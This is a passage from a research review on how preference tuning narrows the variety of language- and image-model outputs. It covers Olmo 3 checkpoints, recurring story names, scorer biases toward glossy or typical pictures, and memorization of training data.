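Some developers release checkpoints, which are copies of a language model saved at different points in training. Researchers can then give the same prompts to the model before and after each stage of tuning. These comparisons show that tuning usually reduces the variety of outputs. It is less clear what the outputs converge on, because researchers have mostly studied repeated names, metaphors and words in finished models.

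### Where Olmo 3 loses variety

Karouzos and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Olmo 3's Think line reasons at length before answering, while its Instruct line answers directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning. A third line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

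The researchers used prompts from 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code and stories. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt at the same temperature and top-p for every checkpoint, then measured the average embedding distance between the final answers. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage.

| Stage | Think, all tasks | Instruct, all tasks | Think, stories | Instruct, stories |
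|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38% | 62% | 44% | 51% |
| DPO | 34% | 39% | 38% | 42% |
| Reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% | 37% | 37% |

Averaged over all tasks, SFT removed 62% of the base model's variety in the Think line and 38% in the Instruct line. DPO then removed a further 4% in Think and 23% in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues link this difference to the training data. Two models wrote all of Think's SFT examples, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. SFT left Think with little variety for DPO to remove.

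The two lines aren't independent, however. Instruct's SFT starts from the Think checkpoint after its own SFT, so it raised variety from 38% of the base level to 62%. The wider range of examples may explain the recovery, but so may retraining a model that has already collapsed.

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. Their rewards covered areas such as mathematics, code and following instructions, but none targeted creative writing, so this result doesn't show that RLHF is harmless. Their stories stayed as varied as the base model's, but an AI judge preferred them only about half the time.

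In the Think and Instruct lines, the Vendi score for stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, out of a possible 16. The same judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The stories became more alike in content but more varied in wording. In the Think line, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so measuring wording alone would have suggested that tuning increased variety.

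Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering narrowed the Think models' answers. Making the models answer without reasoning lowered accuracy on hard tasks but restored almost no variety. Stories were a partial exception, with the average distance rising from 0.199 to 0.245, still less than half the base model's 0.540.

### Lost mistakes and lost good answers

Some of the variety lost in tuning consists of mistakes, and losing those does no harm. Karouzos and colleagues separated lost mistakes from lost good answers on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured the average distance between all 16 answers, then between only the correct ones. If tuning lowered the average distance from 0.40 to 0.20 for all answers and from 0.30 to 0.20 for correct ones, half of the lost variety (0.10 of 0.20) would be a real narrowing of good answers, and the other half would come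 from removing errors.

The share of the loss that was real narrowing varied by task. It was about 83% on a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two sets of programming problems.

Narrowing the range of good answers has a practical drawback. Sampling many answers and voting for the most common one can improve accuracy, but it works best when the answers are not all alike. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. Voting added 15 percentage points for an RL-Zero model, but only 7 for a Think model answering without reasoning, whose correct answers were half as varied.

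This method doesn't work for stories, which have no answer key. The judge's strong preference for the tuned stories suggests that many of the base model's stories were poor, so part of the fall from 6.9 to 2.6 probably did no harm, though we don't know how much. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Alexander Shypula and others, which found that preference-tuned models keep more variety when only high-quality outputs are counted.

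### Tuning can also add variety

Earlier researchers disagreed about which stage is responsible for the loss of variety. According to Skobelev and colleagues, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2024) found that RLHF made summaries more alike, both for the same prompt and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference to variety in instruction following. Other groups found that variety fell most at DPO for stories and at SFT for reasoning. The Olmo 3 results suggest that these findings can all be correct, since the stage that removes the most variety depends on what earlier stages have left.

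Skobelev and colleagues question whether fine-tuning inherently tends to narrow a model's range of answers. They divide the probability that two independent answers from the model match by the probability that two people's answers match. Suppose people split 50%, 30% and 20% among three survey answers. Two random people then agree with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If a model splits 90%, 5% and 5%, two of its answers match with probability 0.815, about 2.1 times the human figure. The model's answers vary too little if this ratio is above 1 and too much if it is below 1.

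They measured this ratio for four small models that were already instruction-tuned. On three large social surveys, three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where they compared program structure instead of looking for exact matches, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. Supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios toward 1, whether they started above or below it.

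They also prove that the gap between the two probabilities of agreement can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If the divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1, so in the survey example the model's probability of agreement must be between 0.28 and 0.48. A model that has learned its examples well must therefore be about as varied as they are. This is consistent with the Think line's large loss, because a model that closely imitates two other models will be about as varied as the two are together. None of this applies directly to preference tuning, which has a different target.

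### Elias in the lighthouse

A model that loses variety could end up repeating a famous work, stock material common in its training data, or a habit of its own. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) provides the best evidence for telling these apart. Hamilton and Mimno used five simple prompts, such as "Write a story", to collect 20,000 stories from a Claude, a Gemini, a GPT and an Olmo model. At least one of eleven words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. About half mentioned a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

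The researchers then looked for the source of these words in 2,700 contemporary novels and in Olmo 3's public training data. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Stories by the four models | Novels | Fiction in Olmo 3's first-stage training data | Fiction in Olmo 3's tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

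The names are far too rare in novels and web fiction to be stock material. They are more common in the tuning data, but only 3,053 of its 78,958 stories contain any of the eleven words. Compared with that data, the models use "Elara" about 11 times as often, "Elias" 46 times and "lighthouse" almost 300 times. The models seem to develop this overuse from a small part of their tuning data.

The size of the amplification is uncertain because the tuning stories were written in response to many kinds of request. Much of this material is fan fiction, where the user had presumably already chosen the characters. A fairer baseline would be the share of characters named Elias in stories whose prompts left the name open, which could be much higher.

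It is also uncertain which stage creates the habit. The eleven words appear in 3.0% of the stories used for SFT, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning, which suggests the later stages may be responsible. But Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each DPO pair. If Elias is equally common in the rejected stories, the pairs would do little to train the model to favor the name. Typicality bias doesn't obviously explain the names either, since they are rare in the base model's training data. The base model might still favor them when prompted for a story, though.

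Olmo 3's checkpoints are public, so researchers could send "Write a story" to the base model and to the model after each stage of tuning, then count the stories that include lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno generated stories only with finished models, so their results don't show whether the base model already tended to write about lighthouses.

Their findings are evidence against convergence on famous examples, at least for stories. Olmo 3's tuning data contains many stories about well-known characters from video games, cartoons and Japanese media. If tuning favored the best-known characters, "Write a story" might return some of them, but none of the eleven words points to a famous character. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that tuning teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which would leave lighthouse keepers as a safe choice. They haven't tested this, but if they are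 right, tuning can push a model away from famous examples.

### Names in other models and languages

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. Their prompts were less generic because each story had to include five given pictograms. When no attempt was made to vary the names, two randomly chosen characters from the same model shared a name 7.3% of the time on average, about as often as if the model had picked at random from a list of 14 names.

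In English, Spanish and German, none of the models' five most common names was among the five most common in official birth or name registers. In French, Leo led both lists, but it accounted for 16.6% of the models' characters and only 0.7% of births. Leo is therefore the best candidate for stock material in this study, though a register of births is only a rough guide to the names in a model's training data.

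Google's Gemma 3 27B often used the name Tiber in English, a habit specific to that model. Elara, Elias and Leo were more widespread, ranking among the five most common names in all four languages. Models from different companies may share habits because they are trained on similar data or on each other's outputs. Olmo 3's Think line, for example, was trained on examples written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

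The narrowness doesn't depend on particular names. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned each model's 20 favorite names, repetition fell overall, but new favorites appeared. Gemma used Hemlock 44 times. Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters before the ban, used Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times. Neither of Llama's names is likely to be a famous example or common in human fiction, so a model can evidently favor a name that is neither.

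### A metaphor that people use too

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of more than 70 language models to 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations. Each model answered each request 50 times, and the researchers measured how similar the answers were by comparing their embeddings. For the 25 models the paper describes in detail, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

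In their best-known example, the researchers asked models for a metaphor about time. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller cluster compared it to a weaver. In another example, two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The motto may be stock advertising language, but the match alone can't establish that. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause of the repetition open, listing the original training data, tuning, memorization and contamination among the possibilities.

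Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the similarity scores exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, between 0.1 and 0.2, as a reference point, though the current version of their paper notes that this isn't a matched baseline. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original tests. The repetition is therefore real but smaller than it first appeared.

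A language model also labeled what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 new answers from 15 models, and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the original study. Weaving, the supposed second cluster, appeared in only 3.3% of the original answers, so they had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones.

The comparison of time to a river is the clearest case of stock material in these studies. Schaeffer and colleagues trace it back to the ancient Greek philosopher Heraclitus. Although well known, it is a common figure of speech that a model can use without reproducing any particular work. People asked for a metaphor about time might also choose the river as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

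Neither study compares a base model with its tuned version on this request, or counts how often the metaphor appears in training data. The river metaphor may dominate because tuning amplified it or because it already dominated human writing. The most effective rewordings of the request, such as telling the model to act as a poet who avoids clichés, reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, averaged over 12 topics. But more answers became impossible to classify, and the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

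### Poems and unrelated words

Some wording is common in poems from all the tuned models studied, and some is common only in poems from one model family. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated 1.1 million poems with 16 tuned models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, but only Gemma 3 models often used "plea". They used it in 26% to 53% of their poems, and no other model used it in more than 2%. Mistral's Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

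"Light" is probably stock poetic vocabulary, since it appears in poems by models from every family, but confirming that would require knowing how often it appears in human poems or in the training data. "Plea" looks like a quirk of Gemma, and so does "unrelentless" for Qwen, where the mistaken word appears in 20 poems. These results are not evidence of convergence on famous poems, because a shared word or a three-word opening is too short to identify a source.

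The comparison with human poets is rough. Counting each word once per poem, the most common 1% of content words made up between 46% and 62% of word occurrences in the models' poems and 25% in a collection of published human poems. But the human collection has 1,442 poems, and each model wrote about 70,000. A larger collection contains more rare words, so its top 1% includes more words and tends to cover a larger share of the text. This could explain part of the gap. Matthews and Hamilton also note that published poets are an unusually demanding standard.

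Models repeat themselves even when a task rewards variety. The Divergent Association Task, a creativity test, asks for ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the test to six tuned models from three families. On average, a model's ten most common words made up 25.5% of all the words it produced. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most common words in all three families.

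These words are neither famous works nor especially common, and the task may favor them because an unusual word is likely to be far in meaning from the rest of the list. If several models learn that "quasar" is a good answer, they can converge on it without having seen it in any particular list. When Schapiro and colleagues strengthened a small set of each model's internal weights, the share of the ten favorite words fell to about 15%, so the models could produce other words. But the researchers didn't trace the favorites to training data or give the test to the base models, so it remains unknown whether tuning caused the repetition.

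## Preference and aesthetic tuning of image models

Developers tune image models with much the same methods as language models. At almost every stage they rely on scorers, networks that predict how much people will like a picture or how well it fits its prompt. Tuning tends to make high-scoring kinds of pictures more common. Widely used scorers give high scores to glossy, typical and good-looking pictures, and tuned models have shifted toward producing them. The same scorers often give low scores to famous works of art.

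### Where scorers enter

A scorer can be used to filter training data. The earliest versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on data filtered with the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores an image from 1 to 10 without using a prompt. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) report in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that the founder of LAION, a non-profit that publishes training data, built the predictor alone from ratings of about 430,000 images. About 60% of the images were photographs from an online competition, and most of the rest were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts.

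Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 81,444 artworks from the online encyclopedia WikiArt to see which kinds it scores highly. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the works that scored at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached that threshold.

Filtering can greatly change a famous picture's share of the training data, because near-identical copies will mostly pass or fail together. If a filter keeps 1 file in 100, including every copy of a famous landscape, that landscape's share of the data grows a hundredfold. If the filter rejects the copies, the landscape almost disappears from the data.

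Another option is to fine-tune on a small set of chosen pictures, as Meta did with its image model Emu (Dai, Hou and colleagues, 2023, *Emu*). Meta started with billions of pictures and used automatic filters, including an aesthetic score and the number of likes, to cut them to 200,000. Annotators reduced these to 20,000, and specialists who knew the principles of photography chose the final 2,000. The specialists' guidelines were to look for vibrant colors, dynamic lighting and an uncluttered background, and to avoid pictures dominated by a single color. On a standard set of prompts, people found the tuned model's picture more appealing than the untuned model's in 82.9% of comparisons.

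Tuning on just 100 pictures raised Emu's win rate against the rival model SDXL from 25% to 60%. So few pictures can't add much knowledge, so this kind of tuning must mostly select among pictures the model could already produce. The filter on likes is the step most likely to let in famous subjects, since popular things collect likes. The tuning may also have repeated pictures often enough to cause copying, as heavy repetition did in the experiments described earlier. It ran for up to 15,000 steps of 64 pictures, so each of the 2,000 pictures could have been used 480 times. Dai and colleagues limited the training to avoid overfitting, but they judged the results by appeal and faithfulness to the prompt, not by copying or variety.

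DPO needs a probability for each picture, which is hard to compute for a diffusion model, so developers use the error in the model's noise predictions instead. They add noise to a preferred and a rejected picture, then adjust the network so that its predictions improve on the starting model's more for the preferred picture than for the rejected one. The choice of pairs determines what the model learns to favor, and developers may use a reward model to choose them. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026), for example, builds pairs from professional photographs and keeps the 512 pairs whose preferred pictures score highest on PickScore, a reward model.

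Reinforcement learning gives the reward model the most influence, because that model scores the generator's new pictures throughout training. Since the reward model is itself a network, some methods also calculate how a picture would have to change to score higher and adjust the generator to match. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes two results of pushing this too far: pictures with unrecognizable content and pictures that are all alike. A KL penalty on departures from the starting model helps only partly, as *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) found with two versions of Stable Diffusion.

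### Preference mode collapse

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how preference tuning affects the variety of a model's pictures. They call it "preference mode collapse" when a model earns high rewards with a narrow range of pictures. They tuned FLUX.1-dev, an open image model, with three existing methods (DanceGRPO, Flow-GRPO and SRPO) and one of their own, D²-Align. The reward came from HPS-v2.1, a reward model trained on human comparisons, either alone or combined with CLIP's score for how well a picture fits its text.

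The benchmark has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of variety: identity, style, layout and tone. The identity prompts describe people of different ages, ethnicities and features, and the score is the average similarity between the faces. The style prompts name 27 art styles, and the score estimates how much of a collection of real paintings the outputs cover. The layout prompts ask for a specific number of objects, such as three boats, and the score rises when the objects' positions differ between pictures made from the same prompt. The tone prompts specify lighting or color, and the score adds up the spread in saturation, brightness and contrast.

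These are the results with HPS-v2.1 alone. Lower is more varied for identity, and higher is more varied for the rest.

| Kind of variety | FLUX.1-dev before this tuning | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | SRPO | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.259 | 0.251 |
| Style | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.234 | 0.253 |
| Layout | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| Tone | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.352 | 0.412 |

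DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO lost variety of every kind, and Flow-GRPO kept only a quarter of the original style coverage. Most of the prompts asked for variety, so this failure is more serious than repetition for a generic prompt. The models returned nearly the same face when the prompts described different people. In a user study, 20 people chose which of the five models best delivered the requested variety. For tone, they chose the original FLUX 26.7% of the time and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

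Preference tuning doesn't always cause collapse. Adding CLIP to the reward raised Flow-GRPO's style score from 0.044 to 0.133 and made DanceGRPO's faces slightly more varied than the original model's. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) introduces SRPO, which uses a relative reward meant to cancel the reward model's general biases. With HPS-v2.1 as its only reward model, SRPO lost variety only in tone.

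D²-Align corrects the reward itself. HPS-v2.1 converts the picture and the prompt into embeddings and scores their similarity. Chen and colleagues noticed that it overrates glossy pictures, and that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowers a glossy picture's score. Instead of choosing such words by hand, they learn a vector b that shifts the prompt's embedding:

corrected prompt = ω × (prompt + b) + (1 − ω) × (prompt − b)

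This has the same form as the guidance formula. At their setting of ω = 1.5, it is equivalent to adding 2b to the prompt, apart from some rescaling. They first freeze the generator and train b for 3,000 steps to find the vector that gives the generator's existing pictures the highest corrected reward. They then freeze b and tune the generator on that reward. The correction probably works by shifting the target toward pictures the original model already makes, so the generator gets less reward for drifting toward glossy ones.

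The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the correction, because some of the difference between methods may reflect how strongly each one optimized the reward. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO trained for 300 steps, but SRPO and the second stage of D²-Align trained for only 20. The two models that collapsed also had the highest HPS-v2.1 scores, 0.361 and 0.367, compared with 0.343 for D²-Align and 0.310 for the original model. SRPO kept its variety, but its score of 0.296 was lower than the original's.

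### Typical but wrong pictures

Glossy style is separate from typical content, since a model could draw both penguins and robins with the same gloss. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tests whether scorers also favor typical content. In one example, the prompt describes an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. One picture correctly shows a single branch, with a cockroach as the animal. The other shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong. A scorer makes an error if it gives the cat picture an equal or higher score.

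Roy and colleagues built 45,400 such pairs with three image models, and used two other models to check that each picture showed what it should. The correct and incorrect pictures scored almost the same on automatic measures of image quality. The pairs cover animals, objects and people. For people, "typical" means an association common in training data, such as one between a nationality and wealth. The table gives error rates on the 900 pairs that six annotators judged.

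| Scorer | Type | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | 9% | 14% | 18% |
| CLIPScore | Text match | 75% | 72% | 68% |
| BLIPv2Score | Text match | 67% | 61% | 57% |
| AlignScore | Text match | 49% | 66% | 68% |
| HPSv2 | Reward model | 75% | 62% | 62% |
| PickScore | Reward model | 68% | 66% | 69% |
| ImageReward | Reward model | 48% | 52% | 38% |
| VQAScore | Questions about the picture | 49% | 53% | 45% |
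| Qwen3-VL-4B | General model as judge | 73% | 62% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | General model as judge | 44% | 49% | 46% |

A scorer that ignored both the branches and the kind of animal would be wrong about half the time. Error rates near 50%, such as ImageReward's for animals, could therefore come from missing small details rather than favoring typical animals. Rates around 70% are better evidence of a bias toward prototypes. Ties count as errors, which could inflate the figures for GPT-5 if it often gave both pictures the same score. The human figures also include pairs where the annotators chose neither picture.

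CLIPScore does as badly as the reward models, although CLIP learned from captioned web images, not human preferences. PickScore and HPSv2 both started from CLIP, so much of their bias may come from CLIP.

Roy and colleagues also trained a corrected scorer, which was wrong on only 2% to 9% of the pairs. But the unusual picture is the correct one in every pair, so a scorer could do well just by favoring unusual animals. Used as a reward, such a scorer might teach a generator to favor them too.

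### From scorer to generator

A scorer that favors typical pictures even when they contain a mistake should favor them at least as much when they don't. Suppose a generator draws nine robins for every penguin when asked for "a bird", and the scorer rates robins 0.1 higher. With β = 0.1, the solution to the KL-regularized objective raises the odds of a robin over a penguin from 9 to 1 to about 24 to 1. A small, consistent difference in reward is enough to cause this shift, even if the generator has no representation of a typical bird.

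No one seems to have tuned a generator on one of these scorers and then tested whether it produces more famous examples, such as robins when the prompt says "bird". The closest experiments concern the gender and ethnicity of people in generated pictures and videos. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared two video models with versions tuned on reward models from the HPS family. When the prompt gave a person's ethnicity but not their gender, the share of men rose from 74% to 76% for one model and from 88% to 92% for the other. When the prompt said only "person", the chance that two videos showed people of different ethnic groups fell from 5.4% to 2.7% and from 12.5% to 11.2%.

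These changes are small, and the untuned models were already very skewed. Cai and colleagues found more convincing evidence by changing the reward model. When they tuned a video model with rewards that favored men or women, its output shifted in the same direction. A reward model's bias toward either gender can therefore pass to the generator. In one of the two human preference datasets they examined, people favored pictures of men for 18 of 26 activities, while in the other, people favored pictures of women for 11 of 18.

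Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, found a much stronger effect without tuning the generator. They adjusted only the starting noise, step by step, to raise a picture's score. The prompts didn't mention race, as in "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital". With HPS or ImageReward as the scorer, more than 80% of the pictures that began with a Black person ended with one classified as White. Scores for pictures of different occupations also tracked women's share of employment in them, which suggests that a picture scores higher when it shows the typical worker. This method raises each picture's score as far as it can, so ordinary tuning could have a much smaller effect.

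Reward models tend to favor attractiveness in people as well as typicality. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and found that attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of five reward models. The exception was ImageReward, whose raters were told to consider fidelity rather than personal taste. Guiding generation with such preferences made faces younger and more feminine, and sometimes produced an attractive face when the prompt asked for an unattractive one.

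### A polished look

The best evidence on style comes from tests with prompts for unconventional images. In *Position*, which argues against a single standard of beauty for image models, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) rewrote 300 ordinary captions to include effects such as poor lighting, clashing colors or gloomy moods. They then used each scorer to compare two pictures against the rewritten prompt, one made from that prompt and one from the ordinary caption. HPSv3 scored the picture from the ordinary caption higher 62% of the time, HPS-v2.1 44%, PickScore 15% and CLIP only 9%.

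CLIP already has the bias toward typical content, with one of the worst records in the test with typical animals. The bias toward polish may have a different origin, as it seems to come mostly from training on human preferences. Training HPSv3 only on pairs where annotators agreed with more than 95% confidence may have strengthened that bias, since unusual tastes are more likely to cause disagreement.

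Guo and colleagues also tested DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1-dev tuned with DanceGRPO on HPS-v2.1 and CLIP. In about 64% of cases, the image it made from the unconventional prompt matched that prompt no better than the image it made from the ordinary caption did. On prompts for faces with particular emotions, tuning raised the score for happy faces from 0.50 to 0.61 but lowered it for angry faces from 0.51 to 0.27. FLUX.1-dev had probably already had some aesthetic tuning, so these figures may understate the total effect of tuning.

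Generic prompts can also bring out a model's own look. In *Spot the Pipeline*, Disley showed 15 experienced users pictures made from prompts such as "a portrait of a person" and asked which of five tools had produced each one. They identified a FLUX model correctly 48% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, but could barely tell three Stable Diffusion variants apart. This doesn't show that tuning created the FLUX look, because users may have recognized the model's level of detail or typical flaws.

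### Famous works

The scorers used in tuning often don't give famous works high scores, though they should if tuning favored those works. Taylor and colleagues found that only 1 of 762 works by Pablo Picasso scored at least 6.5 on the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, and none of 479 by Salvador Dalí or 107 by Andy Warhol did. The predictor gave scores that high to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès and 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard, two far less famous painters of realistic city scenes. It doesn't penalize fame, since the Japanese printmaker Hokusai had more high-scoring works than any other artist in a collection from New York's Metropolitan Museum. It seems to respond to realistic scenery regardless of the artist.

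Newer scorers show a similar pattern. Guo and colleagues report that HPSv3 gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while polished AI images typically score between 10 and 15. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, which would rank tenth of twelve on a leaderboard of image generators. A separate model matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so unrecognizable content probably doesn't explain the low scores. Tuning on HPSv3 should therefore make a generator less likely to produce something like *The Scream* when prompted with "a painting".

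Mannering and colleagues' study includes a rough test of whether people favor familiar faces. Its 47 participants ranked sets of four faces, all described as AI-generated, although half were real photographs of celebrities. Of the two real faces in each set, participants tended to rank the one they found more attractive higher, but they did not rank the one they found more familiar significantly higher. A study this small could miss a modest effect, but it does not support the idea that recognition raises a picture's rating.

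Tuning can even make a model worse at drawing famous characters. In examples from Chen and colleagues, the versions of FLUX tuned with existing methods failed to draw Iron Man and Big Chungus, a well-known internet meme, when prompted. These are selected examples, and the prompts were not generic because they named the characters. They do show that a model can become more uniform while losing famous subjects. Tuning might still make a model more likely to produce a famous picture that has the favored look, such as a Hokusai landscape, but these studies didn't count recognizable works in a model's responses to generic prompts before and after tuning.

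## Preference tuning and the copying of training text

Typicality bias would lead tuned language models to copy more, because memorized passages are among the most likely text they can produce. Experiments so far give this prediction little support. Reinforcement learning weakens some existing memorization and adds little new memorization, while methods that train directly on preferred text add much more. Results are mixed on whether tuned models reuse more training text than base models.

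### What each stage of RLHF memorizes

Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, tracked memorized text through each stage of training. They used Gemini Nano-1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, to fill in missing code. A larger Google model wrote 6,554 short Python programs for the tests. Because these were new, the researchers could control which stage of training used them.

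For about half of the programs, the model had to fill in one missing line. A line counted as memorized if the model's version differed from the original in at most about a tenth of its characters and a control model that had never seen the programs couldn't produce it. The control was necessary because a competent model can often guess the next line of code. In many of the other programs, the missing text was an invented file path that looked like a folder on a real person's computer.

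Pappu and colleagues first used the programs only in supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model memorized 319 lines, and after reinforcement learning it still reproduced between 43% and 47% of them. The abstract's claim that memorized examples survive "in the majority of cases" holds only for the file paths, and only with a fairly strong KL penalty. The fine-tuned model reproduced the paths in 54.8% of completions, and the rate was the same after reinforcement learning with a penalty strength (β) of 0.5. Weaker penalties let the model move further from its starting point, and the rate fell to 46.8% with a β of 0.1 and 12.6% with 0.005.

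In separate runs, the researchers used the programs in other stages. They also tested identity preference optimization (IPO), which is related to DPO and trains the generator directly on preference data.

| Training that used the programs | Lines memorized | File paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.6% | 50% |
| RLHF, with the full programs going only to the reward model | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
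| IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

IPO memorized about as many lines as SFT, probably because both methods train the generator on the text itself. In RLHF, the generator receives only a score for each completion it writes. Reinforcement learning makes completions that the generator already produces more likely, and the generator would almost never produce an invented file path by chance. The comparison isn't exact, since the IPO runs used different generators, and Pappu and colleagues don't explain why IPO reproduced so few file paths.

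The model also memorized few of the prompts used in the reinforcement learning stage. It memorized fewer than 0.5% of them after 70 passes through the data, and the larger Gemini Pro memorized fewer than 1%.

These low rates apply to text that the generator had never seen. The base model may have already memorized a famous poem, so it could produce the poem during reinforcement learning and be rewarded for it. The test with the 319 memorized lines is closer to this case, and there reinforcement learning made the memorized text less common. But there was no particular reason for the reward model in that test to score those lines highly, whereas raters might favor a famous poem.

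### Reward models and tuning data since 2024

A reward model outputs scores, so it can't reproduce text, but it can memorize which answers people preferred. For each of two preference datasets, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 copies of the same reward model, each on a random subset of the data. For each pair of answers, they compared the copies trained on that pair with those that weren't. If the first group gave the preferred answer a 90% chance of winning and the second group gave it 60%, the memorization score would be 0.3.

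The reward models mostly memorized easy pairs, in which people had strongly preferred one answer. They also memorized incidental features, such as which of 21 language models had written an answer. Tuning could pass such a bias on to a generator, which would then imitate one model's style without copying its sentences. Its answers would become more alike without repeating famous works.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found more copying of tuning data than the results from Pappu and colleagues suggest. OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, produced close matches to examples from its SFT data. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, repeated some of its training questions word for word. Many of those questions also became more likely after reinforcement learning, with the probability of some rising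 from about 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000.

The two studies are compatible, because Barbero and colleagues showed that copying occurs but didn't measure what share of the questions the model repeats verbatim. They also counted looser matches as copies. In one case, OLMo 2 reproduced a multiple-choice question with the same problem and answer but different wrong options. The usual character-by-character comparison gave a similarity of 0.70, below the common threshold of 0.9, while an embedding comparison gave 0.99. They estimate that character matching misses at least nine out of ten such cases. Some of these matches resemble the template copies that image models produce. The copied items they present are exercises, not famous texts, and they didn't obtain them through ordinary requests.

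### Base and tuned models compared

Three studies compare base and tuned models by how much of their text matches existing documents, and the results disagree. In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) gave base and tuned versions of GPT, Llama 2 and OLMo models a sentence from a published book and asked for several paragraphs of a novel. They searched 900 million web documents for matching runs of words. Their Creativity Index takes the share of words outside any matching run of at least a given length, and adds up this share over a range of minimum lengths. If a 100-word text contains a single matching run of eight words, the share is 92% for minimum lengths up to eight and 100% for longer ones.

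RLHF lowered the index by 30.1% on average when only exact matches counted, but by only 8.9% when close paraphrases counted too. Tuning therefore seems to have changed the wording more than the content. Lu and colleagues suspect that the models learned a style that people like, which would add stock phrases without increasing recitation. The matching text also came from many sources. The researchers needed about 13 documents on average to match half the words in a tuned model's text, compared with 41 for human writing, whereas a recited chapter would need only one.

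Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, found the opposite effect in OLMo-7B. They measured the share of five-word sequences in its outputs that did not appear in its training data, including the tuning data.

| Task | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a children's story | 37.4% | 42.2% |
| Writing a line of poetry | 41.3% | 70.5% |
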